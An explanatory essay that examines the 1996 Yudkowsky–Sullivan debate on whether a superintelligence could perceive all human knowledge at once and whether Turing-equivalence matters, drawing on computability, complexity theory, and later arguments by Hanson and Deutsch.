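# Could a powerful enough system perceive all human knowledge at once, and does Turing-equivalence matter to superintelligence?

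## What the question is, and what Turing-equivalence means

Two systems are Turing-equivalent if each can compute everything the other can, given unlimited time and memory. The idea dates from the mathematics of the 1930s. It comes up in arguments about superintelligence (a mind far more intelligent than a human's) because it seems to limit how different such a mind could be from ours. If a person with enough paper could work through any calculation the superintelligence performs, perhaps the superintelligence is only faster. The first question is whether a powerful enough system could take in all human knowledge at once, the way people take in a picture, and think with it. The second is whether it matters that people could in principle compute whatever that system computes.

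Eliezer Yudkowsky and Damien Sullivan discussed the two questions together on the Extropians mailing list in December 1996. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote that a system with enough computing power could perceive all human knowledge at once, and called Turing-equivalence "practically irrelevant". Six days later, Sullivan, posting as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), replied under the same heading that Turing-equivalence still mattered in theory, because people could understand what such a mind came up with even if they could not have invented it.

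### Turing machines and the universal machine

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, broke that work into the smallest steps he could think of and described a machine that carries them out. The machine has a tape of squares, each either blank or bearing one symbol from a finite list. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of conditions. For each pair of condition and scanned symbol, a fixed table of rules gives the symbol to print or erase, the direction to move (one square at most) and the condition to enter next.

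The machine in Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 endlessly, using four conditions. In the first, it prints 0 and moves right. In the second, it moves right again, leaving a blank square for rough notes. In the third, it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth, it moves right again and returns to the first. Machines with longer tables can do arithmetic or search for proofs.

Turing's defence of this model bears on the 1996 argument. He assumed that a person can observe only a limited number of symbols at one moment. Nobody can tell at a glance whether two long rows of 9s are the same length; one has to count the figures or tick them off in pairs. But a person who cannot see everything in one look can take several, and so can a machine. The number of symbols seen in each look therefore affects how many steps a calculation takes, but not which calculations are possible. By this reasoning,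 a mind that saw an entire library in one look could compute exactly the same functions as a clerk who saw one symbol at a time. That supports Sullivan, but it also explains how Yudkowsky could accept the point and think it didn't matter, because "at once" is a claim about the number of steps, and the number of steps is irrelevant to what is computable in Turing's theory.

A table of rules can itself be written on a tape. Turing showed how to turn any such table into a string of letters and then into a single whole number (the 0, 1, 0, 1 machine becomes a 47-digit number). He then gave the table for one particular machine, the universal machine, which starts with another machine's description on its tape and prints whatever that machine would print. It writes out the other machine's complete state, searches the description for the rule that applies, writes out the next state, and repeats.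 Ordinary computers run programs on the same principle, so the same hardware can do a different job when it is given a different program.

Many Turing machines are not universal. One that prints 0, 1, 0, 1, for example, will never do anything else. Sullivan's example was a dog, which would not reach human thought even in a billion years. By contrast, anyone who can read, write and follow a rule can work through the universal machine's table by hand until they run out of paper or patience.

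### What the Church-Turing thesis covers

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a method is effective if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, produces the right result in a finite number of steps, can be carried out by a person with only paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity from that person. Long multiplication is an example. The main evidence for the thesis is that Church, Turing and several others defined computation in very different ways, and all their definitions turned out to cover the same functions. Turing thought that arguments for the thesis could only be appeals to intuition, but Saul Kripke and some other logicians have since argued that a proof is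 possible.

The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can compute by rote, though people often credit it with more. Turing proved that his universal machine can match any Turing machine, but not that it can match every kind of machine. Logicians have described imaginary devices that would outdo it. One performs each step in half the time of the step before, so it completes infinitely many steps in a finite time and can determine, for any Turing machine, whether that machine ever halts. No ordinary Turing machine can do that in every case.

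So the argument that people could simulate a superintelligence needs the further premise that a universal machine can simulate the physical system on which the superintelligence runs. The physicist David Deutsch stated a principle of this kind in 1985, but according to the Encyclopedia, neither Church nor Turing ever did. The premise is almost trivial for a mind that runs on digital computers. Yudkowsky conceded that human brains could simulate the greater mind's concepts, adding only that this would take "billions of years of labor", so the two men did not disagree about the premise.

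### Time, memory and the right program

The definition says "given unlimited time and memory", but simulation can require a great deal of both. A simulator has to record the complete state of whatever it simulates, so a person simulating a large mind would need enough storage to hold that mind's complete state. Simulation can also take much longer than the original computation, even between ordinary computing devices. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Computational Complexity Theory* cites a result that when a Turing machine imitates a computer that can jump straight to any place in its memory, the number of steps may grow as the cube of the original number. A million steps can then become something like a million million million, and the two devices are still Turing-equivalent.

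Equivalence also doesn't help anyone find the right program. A universal machine does nothing useful until somebody supplies a program, and a proof that a suitable one exists need not give any hint of how to find it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) reports a suggestion from the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program for human-level conversation may exist but take an astronomical amount of computation to find. A computer could then simulate a human brain, but only with a program that no human could ever write. Similarly, knowing a fact doesn't mean knowing all its consequences, which is why people who know the rules of chess can still lose. Aaronson quotes Turing's remark that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume otherwise.

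That leaves time, which is the subject of computational complexity theory. The theory measures how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, usually written n. If n is the number of digits in a number, school multiplication of two such numbers takes about n² steps. That is polynomial growth, where n appears with a fixed power. A method that tries every string of n zeros and ones takes 2ⁿ steps, which is exponential growth. For a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the arithmetic is:

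| Size n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | a tenth of a microsecond | a microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

A machine a thousand times faster barely changes the right-hand column, because it lets the exponential method handle problems only about ten units larger in the same time. Aaronson compares the gap to the one between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, and argues that a quantitative difference this large should count as a qualitative one.

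As a rule of thumb, complexity theorists generally treat polynomial-time problems as feasible and exponential-time problems as infeasible. There are exceptions, since a method that took n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would be polynomial but useless, and some problems with very hard worst cases are easy in most cases that come up. The rule has still worked well in practice, and it doesn't depend much on the choice of machine. Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that difficulty, like uncomputability, is a property of the function itself, an argument that *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, places near the start of the field. If he was right, the number of steps a hard problem requires grows as steeply for a superintelligence as for anyone else, although a superintelligence can solve larger instances.

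### Finding an answer and checking one

The obvious way to factor 8,051 by hand is to divide by 2, then 3, then 5 and so on through the primes. The first success comes on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Checking someone's claim that the factors are 83 and 97 takes only one multiplication.

With four digits, the difference is a few minutes. With 400 digits, multiplying two candidate factors of 200 digits each takes some 40,000 elementary steps, which is trivial for a computer, while trial division could run through more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have found much better methods, but the best one for ordinary computers still needs a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits, though more slowly than an exponential, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*. Much of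 the encryption on the internet relies on factoring being so much harder than multiplying. In late November 2026, RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* reported that there was still no public confirmation of any AI model breaking the encryption in common use.

P is the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a yes answer always has short evidence that anyone can check in polynomial time. (Strictly, both classes consist of yes-or-no questions, so the question about factors becomes "does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" Someone who can answer that quickly for every k can soon find the factors by narrowing the range.) Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether everything in NP is also in P, and most computer scientists expect that the answer is no. Aaronson compares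 P equalling NP to a world in which everyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

Factoring is a handy illustration, but it is probably not one of the hardest problems in NP, which are called "NP-complete". These include generalised sudoku and planning the shortest tour of a list of cities. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of NP. A quantum computer could in theory factor numbers in polynomial time, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard even for ordinary computers.

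An example closer to discovery comes from a 1956 letter by the logician Kurt Gödel. The problem is to decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Checking a proposed proof line by line is quick, but finding one by brute force means going through up to 2ⁿ strings. For n = 1,000, the universe would run out of usable energy long before the search finished. Yudkowsky had this sort of gap in mind when he wrote that the difference between what a mind can invent and what it can comprehend is somewhat like the difference between P and NP. The analogy is loose, because nobody has defined comprehension precisely enough to use in a theorem. Sullivan also accepted the distinction between inventing and comprehending, and based his reply on it.

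On 23 November 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result does not by itself settle P versus NP. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

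### Computing, computing in time, and understanding

People arguing about superintelligence often confuse three claims: that a system can compute something, that it can do so fast enough to be useful, and that it understands the result.

Very little is needed for something to be computable in principle. Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible conversation up to some generous length, with a suitable next reply for each. Because the table is finite, a machine could in principle converse like a person by looking up its replies there, but the table would be far too large to fit inside the observable universe. If the claim that people could in principle compute whatever a superintelligence computes is true only in this sense, we can infer almost nothing from it about what people could do in practice.

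Carrying out a computation is different from understanding it, because an effective method by definition requires no insight from the person who follows it. A clerk could work through a superintelligence's program for a lifetime and have no idea what it was about. A milder case has already occurred in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians said they believed the 166-page proof was correct, but that James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. A person can also understand a method without being able to complete it in practice. A child who has learned division understands trial division completely, but will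 never factor a 400-digit number with it.

Sullivan's argument depends on the claim that if people could simulate a superintelligence, they could understand it. Yudkowsky's depends on the claim that being able to start the simulation makes no difference if people could never finish it. Neither claim follows from Turing's mathematics.

Yudkowsky holds that a mind with enough computing power could perceive all human knowledge in a single experience and build on it with concepts too large for human brains, regardless of what people could simulate in billions of years. Sullivan holds that a universal mind can understand whatever another universal mind finds, so the gap between people and a superintelligence is one of time, however large in practice. Philosophers who believe in cognitive closure, the idea that a mind's make-up can prevent it from ever forming certain concepts, would reject Sullivan's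 conclusion even if people had unlimited time and paper.

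## The argument that computing power could make all human knowledge perceivable at once

In November 1996, Yudkowsky announced a new essay, "Staring Into The Singularity", on the Extropians list (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). People on the list used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which minds smarter than humans appear and humans can no longer predict the future. He wanted the essay to impress on readers how incomprehensible such minds would be. Sullivan doubted that anyone could know this, since intelligence might level off at some universal point. Yudkowsky replied on 3 December that he had a technical definition of smartness, which he quoted from the essay's first paragraph, and a model of how a mind could go far beyond ours.

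### Four parts of smartness

Under this definition, a mind's smartness consists of what it finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. Yudkowsky explained all four in terms of semantic primitives (concepts that a mind grasps immediately) and semantic structures (thoughts that it assembles from primitives with effort). He gave no examples, but chess has one for each. A "fork" is a chess move that attacks two pieces at once.

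| Part of smartness | What it depends on | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious in retrospect | Which primitives the mind has | Seeing a fork once someone points to it |
| Obvious | How the mind manipulates its primitives | Spotting the fork unaided |
| Comprehensible | How the primitives can fit together | Following a ten-move combination in a book |
| Inventable | How the mind manipulates its structures | Finding that combination during a game |

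His comparison with P and NP, the gap between finding an answer and checking one, applies to both a fork and a ten-move combination in chess. Each is harder to find than to follow once someone shows it.

### The Perceptual Transcend

Yudkowsky defines a Perceptual Transcend as a step after which everything that was comprehensible is obvious in retrospect and everything that was inventable is obvious. In this step, the semantic structures of one generation become the semantic primitives of the next. He wrote that after one such step, a mind would perceive the whole of human knowledge "in a single flash of experience", much as we see an entire picture.

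Most people experienced something like this on a small scale when they learned to read. For a beginner, letters are primitives and words are structures. A child who meets the word "elephant" sounds out the letters one by one, joins the sounds together and eventually recognises the animal. A fluent adult sees the word at once and can focus on sentences and arguments instead. The adult can also write the word without thinking about its spelling, whereas the child had to think about each letter.

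A Perceptual Transcend would not close the gap between finding an idea and recognising it. Suppose people could follow a proof but would never have found it, making it comprehensible but not inventable. To the new mind, the proof would be obvious in retrospect but not necessarily obvious. The new mind would grasp it at a glance if shown the proof, but might still never think of it.

### The steps and the two fallbacks

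Yudkowsky's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Minds have semantic primitives and build semantic structures out of them by effort.
2. With enough computing power, it is possible to automate any semantic structure so that it works as a primitive.
3. A mind in which this had happened to all existing structures would perceive the whole of human knowledge at once.
4. That mind could go on to build further structures out of its new primitives.
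5. Human brains could not comprehend those primitives and could only simulate them over billions of years, so Turing-equivalence makes no practical difference.

He was least sure of the fourth step, and he gave two fallback outcomes in case the best one did not happen.

In the best outcome, the new mind invents a qualitatively new layer of semantic structures. Yudkowsky called this an open question.

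Failing that, the mind can build the old kinds of structure out of the new primitives. One old kind is "if A, then B", where people can put "it rains" in place of A and "the path gets wet" in place of B. If a mind had the whole of thermodynamics as one primitive and the whole of cell biology as another, it could put those in place of A and B, and consider the connection as easily as we consider the one between rain and a wet path. He thought that such a mind should then be able to evolve new kinds of structure that suited its primitives better.

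If even that proved impossible, he still thought it "fairly clear" that enough computing power would allow a brute-force perception of everything people know. He called this the worst case because it might leave all progress automated, with no conscious creativity. He added that people who disliked the result could always go back to being mortal.

Only the best outcome depends on new kinds of thought from the start. In the middle outcome, Yudkowsky expects them to follow later, and the worst outcome doesn't involve them at all. So even a proof that new kinds of thought are impossible would not refute him.

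But the outcomes that assume less also give weaker support to the fifth step. If the mind only perceives existing knowledge by brute force, then each thing it perceives is something a person has already understood, and it's hard to see why people should find such a mind incomprehensible. The middle outcome supports the fifth step better, though the figure of billions of years doesn't follow from anything in the message. If a new structure has ten parts, and each part is an old structure of ten primitives, it contains a hundred primitives. Nobody can hold a hundred things in mind at once, but anyone can read through them in an afternoon. A whole science has vastly more parts, many with parts of their own, so the true figure would be much larger, but Yudkowsky didn't estimate it.

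He acknowledged that the argument was rough. He called it a model of "a" Singularity, as opposed to "the" Singularity, and said he had invented Perceptual Transcends "over the course of maybe thirty seconds". He doubted that a second one would ever follow the first, because he thought there were probably better ways of doing things and had what he called an unjustified faith that superhuman minds would find them. This makes the argument easier to defend in one respect, because it only has to describe one method that would succeed, rather than how a superintelligence will actually work. The second step is that method, so the argument depends on it succeeding.

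### Forste's objection that nothing is being measured

Eric Watt Forste, another member of the list, replied the next day that Yudkowsky was offering a "measure of smartness" without proposing any way to measure anything, which looked to him like hot air. He suspected that what we call intelligence is a cluster of distinct skills that nobody has yet disentangled. He compared the problem to testing the performance of computers, which are far simpler than people. Even desktop workstations had no general benchmark of value, and when somebody asked him to optimise software, he had to ask which aspect they meant. He thought that improving one part of a complex system nearly always makes another part worse, and that most improvements to a very complex system as a whole happen by accident, after which people study the accidents that worked.

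Yudkowsky answered the same day that there are many kinds of semantic primitives, including visual images, motor skills and causal links, and that his definition allows a person to be good with one kind and bad with another. He said he was good at tracing single causal links but unable to put together long chains of them. He also said that the SAT (the American college admissions test) measures the ability to trace single causal links, though he didn't know why, and that Rubik's Cube could probably measure the handling of visual primitives. He knew about trade-offs, and had formulated what he called Algernon's Law, which states that any major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. He added that one computer can still be better than another regardless of benchmarks, as "my PowerCenter 120 beats my old Plus".

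The remark about his computers is a better answer than it looks, because if one machine does everything better than another, we can call it the better machine without deciding how much weight to give each task. A mind that kept all our primitives and added to them might be better than ours in the same way, provided the additions didn't make it worse at anything.

But Forste's main complaint still holds. Yudkowsky offered no evidence for his claim about the SAT, and neither of his tests shows whether a particular concept is a primitive for a particular person. One could instead measure whether the time someone needs grows with the number of parts, a test that the reading example suggests but neither man proposed. A beginner takes longer with each additional letter, while a fluent reader recognises a familiar six-letter word about as fast as a four-letter one. Such a measure would let somebody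 check the claim that "the mind perceives this". Without one, it would be hard to tell a mind that had undergone a Perceptual Transcend from a very fast mind that worked everything out step by step.

### What extra computing power would do

In 1996 Yudkowsky asked for "a hell of a lot" of computing power without explaining how it would turn structures into primitives. The topic came up on the list again when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity, including whether people could understand the minds that came after it. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) claimed more specifically that giving more neurons to one of the brain's abilities would make that ability faster, widen its searches and reduce the feeling of effort. It would also produce what he called a finer perceptual granularity, meaning that a mind could break a concept into its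 constituents almost instantly, think in terms of those constituents, and develop skills that operate on them directly. He assigned this a high probability based on evidence he had personally witnessed, but conceded that it would be difficult to prove without further experiments.

In his illustration, six billion people who know a trillion words between them have no advantage over an AI that has heard only a hundred, if the AI has arrived at the concept of "letter". Presumably, this is because letters let the AI deal with words it has never met, which no memorised list does, however long.

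The 1998 illustration is almost the reverse of the 1996 Perceptual Transcend, since its gain comes from unpacking a concept into smaller ones rather than packing many small concepts into a large one. A good reader can do both, seeing "elephant" as a whole and still noticing when someone has misspelled it. But the 1998 illustration still makes the worst-case outcome less attractive. A mind that perceived all existing human knowledge by brute force, in the units people happen to use, would resemble the people with the trillion words, because it would have all that knowledge but lack the better units.

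Yudkowsky also imagined combining Garry Kasparov, then the world's best-known chess player, with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997. At a low level of integration, Kasparov wonders how to get a queen to a certain square, blanks out for a fraction of a second while the computer examines a million moves, and then has his answer. At a higher level, he doesn't blank out. Each position he looks at already includes information drawn from a million possibilities, and he considers the dozen most plausible positions five moves ahead without going through the moves in between.

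At the lower level, Kasparov is a person using a very good tool. Only the higher level resembles perception, because the results of the computation are part of what he sees. Yudkowsky proposed a similar idea for programming. He compared the way people write code, with no brain area specialized for perceiving it, to learning geometry without a visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. An AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive programs directly, the way we perceive shapes.

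Chess is a favourable case because the rules are fixed and a computer can score positions well enough to decide which ones to pass on to Kasparov. History and most of biology have no comparable scoring rule. Yudkowsky was also unsure how much computing power this would take. He wrote that an AI might need a hundred times the power of a human brain just to be a crude and almost unconscious imitation of one, or might reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of a brain's power, a thousandfold difference.

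### Concepts as building blocks

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) replaced the brief definitions of 1996 with a long theory of how a mind might work. The theory has five layers, each built on the one before: code (or neurons), senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Concepts are reusable patterns that a mind abstracts from experience and keeps in long-term memory. Thoughts are structures that the mind builds from concepts and uses once. Concepts and thoughts correspond roughly to the primitives and structures of 1996, so a Perceptual Transcend would amount to turning people's thoughts into a larger mind's concepts.

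The theory gives a reason to expect that new concepts not only save time but also let an AI find patterns it would otherwise miss. Suppose that an AI is playing a game where it must work out which objects open a lock, and the correct objects are alternately red and green. Checking whether the correct objects have similar colours finds nothing, because they don't. But if the AI already has the concepts "red" and "green", it can label each object and notice that the labels alternate. The concepts reduce the computation needed to find the pattern enough for the AI to find it.

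People do some of this combining without noticing. In the paper, Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a triangular light bulb. When he tried it, he saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges. His mind had turned a flat triangle into a solid shape and rounded off the sharp glass in less than a second, during which a neuron can fire at most about 200 times. He offered this as an introduction to his ideas and said it was not evidence for them. Still, it is a familiar example of fitting two concepts together without conscious reasoning, which step two would require on a much larger scale.

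The same paper contains a warning about how to carry out that step. It compares two ways for an AI to have the concept "five". A programmer could build in a detector that recognises at a glance how many objects are in a group, up to about four billion. Or the AI could develop its own procedure. It would recall an example group of five, pair those objects one-to-one with the objects being counted, and conclude that there are five if nothing is left over on either side.

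The built-in detector is much faster, but Yudkowsky argued that the procedure is better for general intelligence. The AI can relax the rule about leftovers in one group or the other to get "at most five" or "at least five", and it can compare two new groups with each other to get "the same number as". The detector can't be modified in this way, nor can it count groups of objects or the AI's own thoughts unless the programmer provided for that. He called the first defect opacity. A second defect, isolation, is that an AI given a ready-made concept never acquires the related concepts it would have learned along the way.

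So there are at least two ways to "automate a semantic structure as a semantic primitive", with different results. If the structure is sealed inside a detector, the mind can recognise it quickly but can't build with it. The middle outcome described in 1996, in which a mind evolves new kinds of structure on top of its new primitives, seems to need primitives that the mind can take apart again. Fluent readers have these, since they can still spell the words they recognise at a glance.

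The other difficulty that the 2002 theory raises is the amount of computation required. A concept is useful only if it comes to mind when it applies, so a mind has to compare whatever it is thinking about with the concepts it has stored. Yudkowsky guessed that this matching might take more computation than any other process in an AI, and that an AI might have to check only a small part of its stored concepts at any one time. In his most detailed theory, then, an artificial mind might lack the computing power to use everything it knew at once.

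### From each piece of knowledge to all of it

Yudkowsky asserted the second step without arguing for it. He wrote that automating any semantic structure "would seem possible" with enough computing power, then moved on to what would happen afterwards. Reading shows that some structures can become primitives, but only after years of practice with a great deal of text, so the brain's computing power was not sufficient by itself. The message does not suggest how a program would turn structures into usable primitives.

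The word "any" in the definition is also a problem, because it means that a Perceptual Transcend covers everything that was comprehensible, which is far more than everything people know. With 10,000 concepts, there are 10²⁰ ways to string five of them together. Most of these are nonsense, but no mind could store even the sensible ones as separate items. The 2002 paper gives an example of a better approach. A table listing the sum of every pair of 32-bit numbers (numbers up to about four billion) would need eighteen billion billion entries, but a small circuit can add any pair. A mind after a Perceptual Transcend would need the equivalent of that circuit for every subject that people think about. This is a design problem, and more computing power wouldn't obviously solve it.

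Yudkowsky's later account of the senses gives another reason for doubt. Beyond the retina, human vision works only because the scenes we look at are orderly in particular ways, and it would fail on random dots. He thought a sense for computer code that handled every possible program equally well would probably be a design mistake. If perception always relies on regularities in one kind of material, then perceiving contract law, organic chemistry and counterpoint might take three separate senses, and someone would have to work out how to connect them.

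The argument also has a gap between its second and third steps. If every structure became a primitive, a mind could grasp any single piece of human knowledge at a glance, but it wouldn't follow that it could grasp all of them at once. Fluent readers recognise every word on a page instantly, but they still need time to read the page. Yudkowsky bridged this gap by comparing the new mind's experience to seeing a picture, but the comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the eye sees sharply only near the centre of its field. People feel that they see the whole picture at once, while their eyes move around it and pick up the details as needed. According to an estimate cited in the 2002 paper, a visual cortex that gave us our sharpest vision everywhere would need 10,000 times as many cells as the real one.

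Whether the third step can be saved depends on what "perceive" means. It has to mean more than storage, because a hard drive can hold an encyclopedia without perceiving anything. It probably shouldn't mean being aware of every detail at once. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Fun Theory* points out that a mind able to inspect its own workings would need a huge number of additional computations to make every computation visible to its high-level awareness, so it would probably use total inspection sparingly. Awareness of every fact would presumably require a lot of additional computation too.

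The meaning that fits best comes from the Kasparov hybrid. A mind perceives all human knowledge, in this sense, if whatever is relevant to its current thought affects that thought immediately, without the mind having to go and look for it. This is demanding, but it isn't mysterious, and its cost depends on how much the mind has to notice. Take a million items of knowledge and a machine that makes a billion comparisons a second:

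| What the mind checks | Comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One thought against every item | 1 million | a thousandth of a second |
| Every pair of items | 500 billion | about 8 minutes |
| Every set of three | 170 million billion | about 5 years |
| Every set of four | 40 billion trillion | over a million years |

A faster machine would shorten all these times, and a cleverer one would skip most of the combinations. Judging by the table, a system could realistically find everything relevant to a particular question at once, but finding every connection in human knowledge at once looks much less realistic. Even so, someone who could think about a disease and immediately see every relevant result, from every field and in every language, would have an advantage that no human researcher has ever had.

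### Yudkowsky's later view

On his website, Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", which covers the message, the 1998 essay and the 2002 paper. He no longer considers the 2002 theory useful for building an AI, although he still thinks it is a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. He also writes that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the long trend towards cheaper computing power. His later account centres on an AI that is smart enough to rewrite itself and so become smarter still. It relies much less on raw computing power, which was the basis for nearly all of his 1996 argument.

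Yudkowsky also changed how he described intelligence. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls how he arrived at the idea of an "optimization process" that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Human intelligence and natural selection are both examples. Natural selection produces eyes and wings without perceiving anything, so the idea doesn't depend on primitives, structures or flashes of experience. He went on to describe intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, so if two minds can achieve the same things, the one that needs far less time and computation is more intelligent.

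That description keeps the claim about Turing-equivalence without relying on the Perceptual Transcend. A person who spent billions of years simulating a superintelligence would need enormous resources to get the same answers, and would therefore be much less intelligent by this standard, even if both could compute the same things in principle. The description doesn't settle whether the person would understand the answers, which is the point on which Sullivan disagreed with him.

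## The argument that people can already understand anything a stronger mind can

Earlier on the day Yudkowsky explained the Perceptual Transcend to the list, Sullivan had used Yudkowsky's own terms to argue against him. Sullivan wrote that minds much stronger than ours would be vastly ahead of us in what they could invent and what they found obvious, but only our equals in what they could comprehend.

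Sullivan rejected the "super-strong" Singularity, in which the new minds think on a level that people can't comprehend at all, but he still didn't expect the future to be ordinary. If someone turned the whole Earth into a brain and used it to solve one hard deal of the card game FreeCell, he would have called that a Singularity, even though anyone who knows the rules could understand what the brain had done.

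When Yudkowsky wrote that people could simulate the new minds' concepts only through billions of years of labour, Sullivan took this as a concession that people could do it in principle. He argued that a dog that ran for a billion years would still think like a dog, but a person who worked for long enough would finish the simulation. He accepted that Turing-equivalence might be irrelevant in practice when comparing a person with a brain 1,000 kilometres across, but thought it still mattered in theory.

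Sullivan added in brackets that people could also invent whatever the larger brain invented, though it would take even longer. This follows if people can recognise a good idea when they see one. Anyone who can check proofs, for example, could eventually find any proof that exists by going through every candidate. But the method fails for any idea whose merits a person couldn't recognise even after reading it, so it assumes that people can understand whatever the larger brain can. Sullivan gave no argument for going from "we can simulate them" to "we could understand them".

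### BlooP, FlooP and GlooP

Sullivan took an analogy from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which describes two simple programming languages, BlooP and FlooP, and imagines a third, GlooP.

In BlooP, a program must set the maximum number of repetitions for each loop before the loop starts, so every program eventually stops. This is enough for a great deal of mathematics. To find out whether 8,051 is prime, for example, a program can try dividing it by each number from 2 to 8,050, which takes fewer than 8,051 repetitions.

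FlooP removes the maximum. A FlooP program can look for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and keep looking until it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so the program might run forever.

FlooP can compute things that BlooP can't. To prove this, we can make a numbered list of all the BlooP programs that turn one whole number into another. We then define a new function whose value for any number n is the output of program n on n, plus 1. If program 3 squares its input, for example, it gives 9 for 3, and the new function gives 10. The new function differs from every program n on the input n, so no BlooP program computes it. A FlooP program can compute it by generating the list as far as program n, running that program on n, and adding 1. This works because every BlooP program eventually stops.

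GlooP would be a language as far beyond FlooP as FlooP is beyond BlooP. The same trick doesn't produce one, because FlooP program n might run forever on input n, leaving no answer to add 1 to. No program can reliably pick out the FlooP programs that always stop, so we can't avoid the problem by listing only those. The Church-Turing thesis implies that GlooP does not exist, because FlooP can already compute everything a Turing machine can, and by the thesis no step-by-step method can do more.

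In Sullivan's version, Yudkowsky is like BlooP. He sees an enormous difference between himself and FlooP, and imagines that there must be a GlooP with an equally large lead over FlooP. Sullivan, as FlooP, doubts that anything higher exists. He admits that GlooP might exist beyond our imagination, that he isn't sure he is right, and that he doesn't know enough mathematics to appreciate a proof if there is one.

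The analogy shows that a huge jump in ability can be the last one of its kind, so we can't infer from the gap between dogs and people that there must be a similar gap above people. But it doesn't show that minds are like programming languages in this respect. Sullivan only said "if" humans, or some of them, are the equivalent of FlooP. The levels also don't measure how good a program is. Two chess programs written in FlooP would be on the same level even if one lost every game and the other beat the world champion.

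### Language as a threshold

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to think that people are past such a threshold. Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson objected that this treats intelligence as a single scale, on which each creature finds anything far above it incomprehensible. He said that researchers in language, logic and computation instead distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, a limit that people don't have.

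Hanson granted that understanding the most successful new minds might require concepts nobody has developed yet. But he saw little reason to think those concepts couldn't be explained to us, or that we couldn't develop them ourselves. His example was quantum computers, which people had learned a lot about after only a few years of serious work.

Hal Finney made a much more modest claim than Hanson or Sullivan in the list discussion that year. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, which works quite well even though they know nothing about human society. People might likewise correctly predict some simple things about a superintelligence without appreciating its thoughts. A person could know that a superintelligence will want more electricity, for example, without understanding its physics.

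Hanson also argued that a limit on how much complexity one person can handle wouldn't apply to humanity, because groups already understand things that none of their members do. In the same discussion, Sullivan reported hearing that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He concluded that companies and markets are already superintelligences of a sort, because they combine many people's thinking through language, writing, contracts and prices, and a chief executive's decisions depend on far more processing than one brain could do. He wrote that the Singularity had already happened as far as superhuman accomplishments were concerned.

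This doesn't fit well with what he wrote in 1996. If nobody fully understands a 747, then there are already things no individual understands, and the "we" who can understand everything must be either a group or one person with unlimited time. The second reading is reasonable for an aircraft, since any engineer could learn about any single part, and one who lived for centuries might learn about them all.

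Every part of a 747 is small enough for some person or team to understand, because people designed it and had to explain their work to each other. A superintelligence would not have to divide its ideas into pieces of that size when designing something. Hanson's argument depends on it being able to do so on request, which it might be.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch made the most developed case for universality in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly in response to the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that this can't be so. He went through the argument again with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *David Deutsch*, dividing it into a hardware part and a software part.

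The hardware part starts from the universality of computation. A brain can run any program that any other computer can run, limited only by its speed and memory. People have extended their memory with pencil and paper for centuries, and if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Deutsch then considers whether another being might have special hardware for a kind of thought that we lack. His example is a person born without the part of the brain needed for love. Electrical and chemical signals connect that part to the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it and allow the person to love. By this argument, special hardware only adds computing capacity, so the other being could differ from us only in speed and memory.

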